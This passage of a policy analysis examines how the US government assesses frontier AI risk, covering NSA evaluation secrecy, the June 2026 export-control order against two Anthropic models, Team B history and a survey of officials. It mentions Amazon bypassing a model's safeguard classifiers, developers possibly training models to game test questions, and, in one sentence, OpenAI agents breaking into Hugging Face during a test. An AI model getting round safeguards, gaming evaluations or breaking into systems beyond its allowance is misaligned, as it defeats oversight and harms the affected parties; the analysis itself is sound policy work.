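Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centers would add time and cost, which Liu considers manageable.

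The centers would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors one of Liu's suggested assessors, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which would therefore be judging the work of its own funder. An Energy Department laboratory would be a better choice, because many of its staff hold clearances and most of its funding comes from outside the Defense Department. It could also avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance and reviewing a sample of past decisions, instead of repeating every test within the 30 days.

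The case for keeping parts of the process secret is strong. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the scores would mean little. If they knew the exact threshold, they could aim just below it. Foreign intelligence services could use the tasks to learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most, and perhaps to learn about unfixed flaws. According to Bot Mutiny, the government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists.

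These reasons apply well to the test questions and customer lists, but much less to the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts, or how a developer can challenge a decision. CAISI has shown that partial disclosure is possible. It publishes PortBench results and explains in a paragraph what PortBench measures and how it calculates the score, but keeps the tasks secret. The NSA could at least publish how many models it has tested and how many it has designated, since this would not help anybody cheat.

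The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. For example, a rule might admit any company whose software runs in a large share of hospitals. Publishing such a rule wouldn't reveal a customer list, and a company the government turned down could check whether officials had followed it. At present, a bank that doesn't get early access can't tell whether it failed some standard or wasn't a customer of the right AI company.

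CAISI could in principle act as an outside check on the NSA, since it belongs to a different department and knows how to test models. But two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff have recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right, but even with more money, the center would be a poor check on the NSA if it couldn't publish unwelcome results.

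### A finding from the developers

The government sometimes learns about a danger from the developers who found it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that they had told the US government before the public. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They didn't name the algorithms or describe their methods.

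Officials had evidently taken the matter seriously by then. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The agency saw no immediate threat either.

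A discovery like this can reach officials much faster than a commissioned report, which took sixteen months in Gladstone's case. The companies have not said when they made their discoveries, so the exact delay is unknown, but the government learned of them before the public did and without arranging a study.

The finding is also far more precise than the Gladstone report's warning about loss of control, which gave officials much less to act on. It is a mathematical claim about a weakness in an algorithm, so officials could use it to identify which systems to replace, and they had replacements available.

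The comparison is less one-sided on outside checking. Anyone can read the Gladstone report and dispute its reasoning, while the public can't yet examine the cryptographic work. But experts who have the details can verify that work without trusting the companies, as the British agency apparently did, and the companies could publish the mathematics for every cryptographer to check once the vulnerable algorithms are out of use. The private interviews behind the Gladstone report can't be checked in that way, even later.

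The discovery also shows that benchmarks can miss dangerous abilities. ExploitBench uses flaws that people have already found and fixed, so testers can score the results. No such test could have included cryptographic weaknesses that nobody knew about. A model may therefore have a dangerous ability that appears only when skilled people let it work on an open problem, and the developer's staff are usually the first who can do this. Executive Order 14409 does not require them to report what they find.

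## What happened when the government restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by shutting both off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model. Officials have published very little about the assessment behind the order.

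### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous cyber requests and stop the model from answering them.

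The government had a chance to examine Fable 5 before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours beforehand trying to break the model's safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew the release date and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

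Officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved 111 organizations for access to an earlier version, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) says officials considered export controls at that point but held off after Anthropic cut the company's access. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

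On 11 June, Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Jassy reportedly added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. The next day, senior officials held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline.

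The two sides disagree about what happened on those calls. Most of what is known comes from unnamed people quoted by Axios, Politico (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026) and Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version under his own name.

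| Point in dispute | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Officials spent hours asking the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily | The company got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
| The response | Amodei said the problem wasn't serious and refused to fix it | Amodei asked for time and information, and nobody refused to fix anything |
| The weakness | It gave users the dangerous cyber abilities of Mythos | It revealed minor flaws that weaker models could also find |
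| The release | Officials had said that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order | Officials knew about the release and didn't object |

Parts of both accounts could be true. An Anthropic source told Axios that the deadline came in a 1 p.m. call, so it would have expired at 2:30. Lutnick's letter arrived almost three hours later. Officials may well have opened with an ultimatum and then spent the afternoon trying to persuade Amodei to comply.

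### The "is-informed" letter

Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce usually keeps these letters private. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used them to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce can issue a letter much faster than a new regulation, and without sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

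Export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". This is why the letter could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

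Both grounds are open to challenge. Anthropic's foreign customers never receive a copy of the model, which stays on a server and sends back answers. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals from every country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

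Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued to overturn the order on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The company had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the legal questions may stay open until the department tries something similar.

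The government's legal position had some support. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export controls have long covered software and technical data as well as physical goods. But they were difficult to apply to a service that people use continuously over the internet.

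### The assessment behind the order

The letter is the best-documented part of the government's reasoning because several news organizations obtained copies. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A Bloomberg story in News Times (2026) says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, so the letter does not show what evidence officials had. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a weakness.

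Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls at Commerce, testified in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked him about Jassy's contact with the White House, which he would not confirm or deny. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, adding that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing unit. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

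Kessler, a responsible official, told Congress that there was an evaluation. The testimony does not establish who wrote the evaluation, when, or whether it covered the weakness that Amazon had found.

The rest comes from press reports. A White House official told Politico that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". That could mean NSA specialists reproduced the result, or only that someone there read Amazon's report and found it plausible. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the order.

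Kessler could have meant at least three things by an evaluation. One is the testing before release, but officials reportedly raised no objection after it. Another is a review of Amazon's findings, which would have taken about a day. The third is earlier work on the spread of Mythos, from the weeks when the NSA was reportedly asking for controls. This last one fits his phrase about "dissemination" and his denial that a phone call was the basis. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a way around Fable 5's safeguards reveals little about a model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to chosen organizations. If this explanation is right, Amazon's warning prompted a decision that some officials already wanted to make.

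People also disagree about how serious the weakness was. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic's result is good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves. But it doesn't rule out that the same method would have worked on harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, which is what officials seem to have feared. Outsiders can't settle the question without Amazon's report.

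### How the order ended

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). The lawmakers asked which technical evaluations supported the order, who prepared them, whether other models had the same ability, and what would have to change before Commerce would lift the restrictions.

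On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time. Four days later he withdrew the order entirely, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

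By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted more harmless coding work. On the day of the withdrawal, the company announced four commitments:

- It would give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, with staff to help the testers.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and share the fixes for testing.
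- It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic described these as partly a continuation of existing work, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained. Only the general promise in Lutnick's letter of 26 June clearly predates the withdrawal. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. If officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, as press accounts reported, they settled for less. Many experts think such safeguards are impossible for any current model.

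Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, so that there would be "alignment across the U.S. Government". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, took this to mean that the model was aligned with US interests, but Lutnick's words refer to agreement among government agencies. Neither meaning is the technical sense of alignment. The word "approve" matters more because it suggests licensing, and Executive Order 14409, signed four weeks earlier, had ruled out using its voluntary testing process as a licensing system.

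### Three readings of the order

The best defense of the order is that officials had to act before they could be sure. Anthropic had decided that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to bypass, the danger was foreseeable by the company's own reasoning. Criminals might have found the same method within days, and the theft of a hospital database can't be undone. This defense is strongest for the first weekend and weaker after that, because Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials almost daily and both sides could test the method.

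Critics of the assessment also have a good case, because the order did not match the danger that officials described. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have cut off a Danish hospital trying to fix its software but let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made a similar point in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. She called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it kept allies from using the models for defense. The mismatch probably came from the law as much as from poor analysis. The June executive order gave officials no way to stop a release, so they used a power that covered foreigners.

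Others suspect political pressure on a company that had defied the administration. In March, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks had accused it of using fear to win favorable regulation. Only Anthropic is known to have received a letter, although Jassy's reported warning covered every developer's frontier models. Anthropic had also just filed to sell shares to the public, which made it an awkward time to resist.

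Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and some evidence supports him. Both sides had described their spring meetings about Mythos as productive, and an official told Axios that other companies' models were not as dangerous as Mythos. OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also accepted limits on its new models that month. There is better evidence that officials wanted to make developers in general cooperate. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

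These readings are compatible. Officials could have been sincerely alarmed, short of evidence and quicker to act because they distrusted the company. The public record best supports the complaint about the assessment, because that complaint depends on the wording of the order and Kessler's testimony, while the other two readings depend on what officials were thinking.

### What an earlier assessment could have supplied

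Anthropic wrote afterward that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a weakness in a model's safeguards. After the shutdown, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale that scores a weakness on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. None of these criteria required knowledge of Fable 5, so a commissioned assessment could have proposed a standard like this months earlier. With such a scale, officials on 11 June would have known to ask for tests of whether weaker models could do what Amazon had shown and whether the method also worked on tasks that only Mythos could do.

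An assessment could also have set out the possible responses. Anthropic now sends blocked requests to an older model, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June limited Mythos 5 to approved organizations. Either would have been a milder first step than a ban on all foreign nationals. Assessors could have asked developers whether they could sort users by nationality, learned that they couldn't, and warned officials that banning foreigners would mean shutting the models down for everyone. The Gladstone report had called for contingency planning in 2024, though for larger emergencies.

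Outsiders could also have estimated the damage from a shutdown in advance. Customers lost a tool they had begun to rely on. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. The order also hurt the government's program to promote American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind the program was evidently "no longer relevant" to decision-makers.

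With an estimate of the cost, officials could have used a simple rule. A shutdown is worthwhile on a given day if

reduction in the chance of an attack × loss from the attack > cost of the shutdown

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown costs $20 million a day and a major attack would cost $10 billion. The shutdown is worth its cost only if it lowers the daily chance of an attack by at least 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. If attackers can do the same thing with a weaker model, the reduction is close to zero and the shutdown isn't worthwhile, even if the ability is alarming.

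A commissioned assessment could have roughly estimated the two amounts of money, but not the reduction in risk, which depended on how far this method got past Fable 5's safeguards and on who else knew about it. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy called Bessent, so only people with access to the model and to Amazon's report could have found out these things.

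## What limits the use of such assessments for policy?

Even when an outside assessment is well timed, officials have to consider who wrote it, what question the authors answered and how much anyone can know about the subject. The best-studied example of how the choice of authors can weaken an assessment comes from the Cold War.

### Authors who already have a view

In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The board asked for an experiment in which outsiders would study the agencies' secret data to see whether it supported different conclusions. William Colby, then the director of central intelligence, blocked the first request in 1975. His successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976.

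The outsiders, known as Team B, formed three groups, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the objectives group, which reported its findings in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). The organizers had deliberately picked members known to take a "more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. They gave the group twelve weeks to consider whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than official estimates suggested.

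The group decided that there was a good case. It accused the government's analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It believed these leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. The group added a disclaimer, much like the Gladstone report's, saying that the views were its own.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the makeup of the group on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. But the committee supported outside review and found that the two technical groups had contributed constructively. The choice of members probably matters less on technical questions, because measurements can settle a dispute about a missile's range but not one about a government's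 intentions. The committee recommended that future panels represent a broad range of opinion and that sponsors supervise them more closely.

Senator Gary Hart, a member of the committee, called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, another member, replied that the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. Moynihan's argument justifies using a team of critics to find faults in an existing estimate, but not using their conclusions as a new estimate, because nobody asked the critics to look equally hard for evidence on the other side.

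Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. Team B does poorly on that test in at least one respect. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a critical account, Anne Hessing Cahn's history of the affair found that some of the CIA estimates Team B attacked were themselves too high, especially those of Soviet military spending. *From the Archives* (2025), a defense of Team B from the nuclear policy think tank NIPP, reprinted parts of Team B's report and argued that some of the analytical mistakes the report described still affect American assessments. Team B may have identified real mistakes in how analysts work even where its own conclusions about the Soviet Union were wrong.

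The problem is probably worse for a contractor's report. Officials could compare Team B's conclusions with the agencies' own estimate, but the State Department had no known official estimate of catastrophic AI risk to compare with Gladstone's. People who worry about a danger are also more likely to bid for a contract to study it. An agency could pay for two shorter studies by people who disagree, and have each team criticize the other's draft. The teams would need to be evenly matched. In 1976 the agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous outsiders, which the Senate committee considered a mistake.

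### The question behind the answer

Team B's instructions also favored the conclusion that Soviet aims were more ambitious. A capable group can make a good case for almost anything, so it would have been fairer to ask how likely that conclusion was and what evidence there was against it.

Two sets of advice on AI from 2024 also show how a group's mandate can shape its recommendations. The State Department had asked Gladstone about the security risks of advanced AI, and Gladstone proposed slowing its development, with a legal ceiling on training. Less than nine months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to report on what trade and economic relations with China mean for US national security. Both groups took AGI seriously as a source of national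 power, but the commission's mandate was to look for ways China could get ahead rather than ways AI could cause harm.

An official who received both documents would have needed to weigh the two dangers together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government race to AGI would cut the chance that China gets there first from 30% to 15%, but raise the chance of losing control of an AI system from 2% to 4%. The race is worthwhile, leaving aside its cost, if

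15 × harm if China is first > 2 × harm from loss of control

It therefore makes sense only if China getting there first would be more than 2/15, or about 13%, as bad as losing control. A study of AI risk alone would estimate the 2, and a study of competition with China would estimate the 15. Neither would settle how much worse one outcome is than the other, which is partly a question of values.

After Team B, the Senate committee advised that policymakers "must define the questions, not the answers". A sponsor can follow this advice by asking the authors to estimate how their main recommendation would affect the dangers outside their mandate. Gladstone would then have had to estimate how much a ceiling would reduce the American lead, and the commission how much a race would increase the risk of an accident.

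### Subjects that officials leave out

Official assessments can be selective too. The intelligence agencies released their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), they gave AI much more prominence than in the previous two years. They called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", named China as the most capable competitor, said that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and warned about autonomous weapons.

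But Defense One found no meaningful discussion of AI in election interference or disinformation in the 2025 assessment or at the Senate hearing that day. In 2024, the assessment had warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to create fake content, and intelligence leaders had talked about election interference at length. The 2025 edition mentioned Russian deepfakes but not their purpose or consequences.

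Analysts may have left out automated disinformation because they thought other uses of AI mattered more. They may also have had less information or been reluctant to raise the subject, because the administration had been dismantling government efforts against disinformation, including an office at the State Department. Either way, the omission does not mean they found the danger to be small. In a survey of national security practitioners that began six weeks later, 51% ranked automated disinformation among the top three threats from AI.

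Outside authors can write about subjects that officials avoid, but an agency that drops a subject from its own assessment is unlikely to pay someone else to study it. Congress would therefore probably have to order the work.

### Secrecy and leaks

Secrecy is sometimes necessary, but it can leave the public with a distorted account. The Team B documents were highly classified, yet details reached newspapers in what the Senate committee called "garbled and one-sided form". A December 1976 press article said that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The committee said this was false, but readers at the time had no way to check. Hart proposed keeping the estimates secret while regularly releasing whatever was safe, so public debate would depend less on leaks.

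Officials also keep advice secret so that advisers can speak frankly. In *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff, 2019), a political scientist and a former Pentagon official advised the National Security Commission on AI on how to have an impact. The government later released the memo with nearly all the recommendations blacked out, but left in the statistics behind them. That is a reasonable compromise, because outsiders can check the statistics without knowing whom the advisers thought the commission should hire.

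A contractor can publish the reasoning behind its report and keep dangerous details in a restricted annex. This is harder to do with the NSA's classified tests of AI models.

### Uncertainty that research may not remove

The survey of practitioners found little agreement among specialists about the chance of losing control of AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people to more than 70 questions about AI threats, timelines, warfare and policy. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. Most respondents (87%) had worked for the US government or still did.

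Respondents most often named deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, with 72% ranking it among the top three threats from AI. Their median forecast for AGI was 2032. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. They were also evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical.

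A summary can easily distort such numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a web page about the survey, says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave. Someone who gives that answer thinks AI will probably stay under control.

Some people conclude that officials can't base policy on estimates this uncertain. But a decision may not require a precise estimate. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. It pays for itself if

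chance of catastrophe × 0.5 × $1 trillion > $1 billion

which means any chance above 0.2%. Experts whose estimates run from 1% to 20% should all support it. If the precaution costs $50 billion, the break-even chance rises to 10%, and the same experts will disagree. An assessment that reports the break-even chance for each recommendation shows officials which decisions depend on the disputed number.

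The practitioners agreed much more about some policies than about the odds. Almost all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That requirement is easy to support because it has few drawbacks and already fits US policy. Support fell to 56% for a ban on AI systems that kill without human authorization, because such a ban could deny the military an advantage it wants.

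### How much risk is acceptable?

A recommendation combines an estimate of a danger with a judgment about how much danger to accept. The survey is useful because it separates the two. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe (at least 10 million deaths) before 2050. They also judged how high a chance of catastrophe society should tolerate in exchange for the wealth and power that would come from leading in AI. They answered both questions by choosing a range of probabilities.

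Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's two answers. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions:

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% |
| In the same range | 16% |
| In a lower range | 39% |

The top two rows together give the survey's best-known result, that 61% of those who answered the question put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone who took part, but the foreword to the survey report attributes the view to "a majority of respondents".

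Nine of the 34 people chose the same range for the risk they expected and the risk they thought society should accept. Some of them may have thought the risk was below their limit, since someone who put the risk at 1% and would accept 4% could have chosen the same range twice. Only the other 25 clearly thought the risk exceeded what society should accept. Even they might not support a pause in AI development, because they could believe that other countries would continue and the risk would be just as high.

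The sample may also be biased. The institute recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and about a third of the recipients completed the survey. People who already worry about AI were probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on it, although the $150 payment may have attracted some others. A larger sample does not correct for skewed recruitment, although the foreword presents the number of participants as a protection against bias.

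The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, had also published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The paper also describes its method and lists most of these weaknesses, so readers can judge the results. The survey is good evidence that some experienced officials think the risk is too high, but it can't show what share of all officials agree.

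The answers about acceptable risk matter for policy even with these limitations. About 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. A 1% chance of losing 10 million lives means an average loss of 100,000 lives, and a 20% chance means two million. Two officials who both put the risk at 3% could therefore disagree about whether to continue, and further research on AI would not settle the matter.

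A contractor has no special authority to set the limit on acceptable risk for everyone else. It can estimate how much each option would reduce the risk and what it would cost, then state which limit its recommendation assumes. Elected officials can choose a different limit without disputing the technical findings.

### Advice without the power to bind

Governments sometimes ask for advice without intending to follow it. In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), the political scientist Amy Zegart identified three reasons why presidents appoint commissions: to win support for their own policies, to obtain new information, and to bring opposing interests to a compromise. Commissions can also give presidents what Holland, in *Commission the Truth*, calls "temporary shelter" from political storms. The State Department's tender for an AI study best fits the search for information. An official seeking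 information could have found the report useful without adopting any of its recommendations.

Tama and Kirchhoff give figures for how often the government follows commissions' advice. Tama studied all 55 national security commissions that Congress or the executive branch created between 1981 and 2009, and checked the status of each one's most prominent recommendations two years after it reported.

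| Type of commission | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created after a crisis | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Created without a crisis | 31% | 17% | 52% |

These figures count policies that the government adopted, whether or not the commission was the reason. After an embassy bombing, officials might pay for better security without any advice. Tama therefore also interviewed 209 people and asked those who knew each commission to rate its effect on policy from one to five. Loch Johnson, in a set of reviews of Tama's book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*), questions these ratings because some rest on only two interviews. Two interviews are clearly too few, although Johnson was not a neutral judge, since he had worked for a commission that scored below average and thought it deserved better.

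Zegart reached a more pessimistic conclusion about twelve commissions and task forces that examined intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most agreed that reform was needed, but the government did little. Tama attributes the difference partly to Zegart's stricter test, which required officials to carry out a recommendation and not merely adopt it. Most of Zegart's cases also took place when there was no major crisis, and one would expect less success at such times based on Tama's figures.

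A commission can do well without a crisis. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to improve US cyber strategy, and the commission reported in March 2020. *Recipe for Success* (2025), published by FDD, the think tank that houses its successor project, found that the government had fully or partly carried out 58% of the commission's 82 recommendations within two years. That is somewhat above the overall figure of 48% (31% plus 17%) in Tama's data, but the comparison is rough because Tama counted only each commission's main recommendations, while FDD counted all of them.

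The commission's methods probably helped get its recommendations adopted. Four members of Congress and four executive branch officials served on it, so people who would have to act on the advice helped write it. The staff turned 54 recommendations into draft laws, and Congress put 22 of the commission's provisions into the next defense bill.

A contractor could make an assessment easier to use for policy by drafting legal text and consulting officials early. Early consultation matters because agencies can take months to study a finished report, and by then the administration may be leaving office. The State Department received the Gladstone report less than eleven months before a change of president.

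A contractor would find it much harder to copy a commission's political standing. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) attributes a commission's influence mainly to the credibility it gets from independent, well-known members of both parties. Gladstone had no such members, so even 31% is probably too high a starting estimate for the share of a contractor's recommendations that the government will adopt. There is no similar count for contractors' reports.

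Keeping assessments nonbinding also protects the public from bad advice. If Team B's conclusions had been binding, the government would have had to plan around a one-sided estimate. Officials should be free to reject an assessment, but they could still publish their reasons so that Congress can tell whether they disagreed with it or never read it.

### Reports that outlive their evidence

An assessment of AI can become outdated quickly. The practitioner survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some respondents might have answered questions about loss of control differently if they had known about the break-in.

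However, an old report can still become influential. In January 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. The new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the two chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. The bill led to the creation of the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

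The commission's proposal stayed relevant because it concerned how to organize the government, which had changed little. Parts of an AI report could stay relevant too, such as advice on which agency should take charge in an emergency. Numbers tied to particular models become outdated much faster. After an AI disaster, officials in a hurry might adopt a computing limit from a 2024 plan without noticing that it would ban nearly every current frontier model.

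Authors can reduce the danger of officials relying on outdated advice by stating when a recommendation expires. A proposal to limit training could require officials to recalculate the limit once an equally capable open-weight model is available or after twelve months, whichever comes first. The agency would also need to fund the recalculation. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's successor project similarly publishes a yearly review of each recommendation, and the commission wrote further papers on subjects that its original report had missed.
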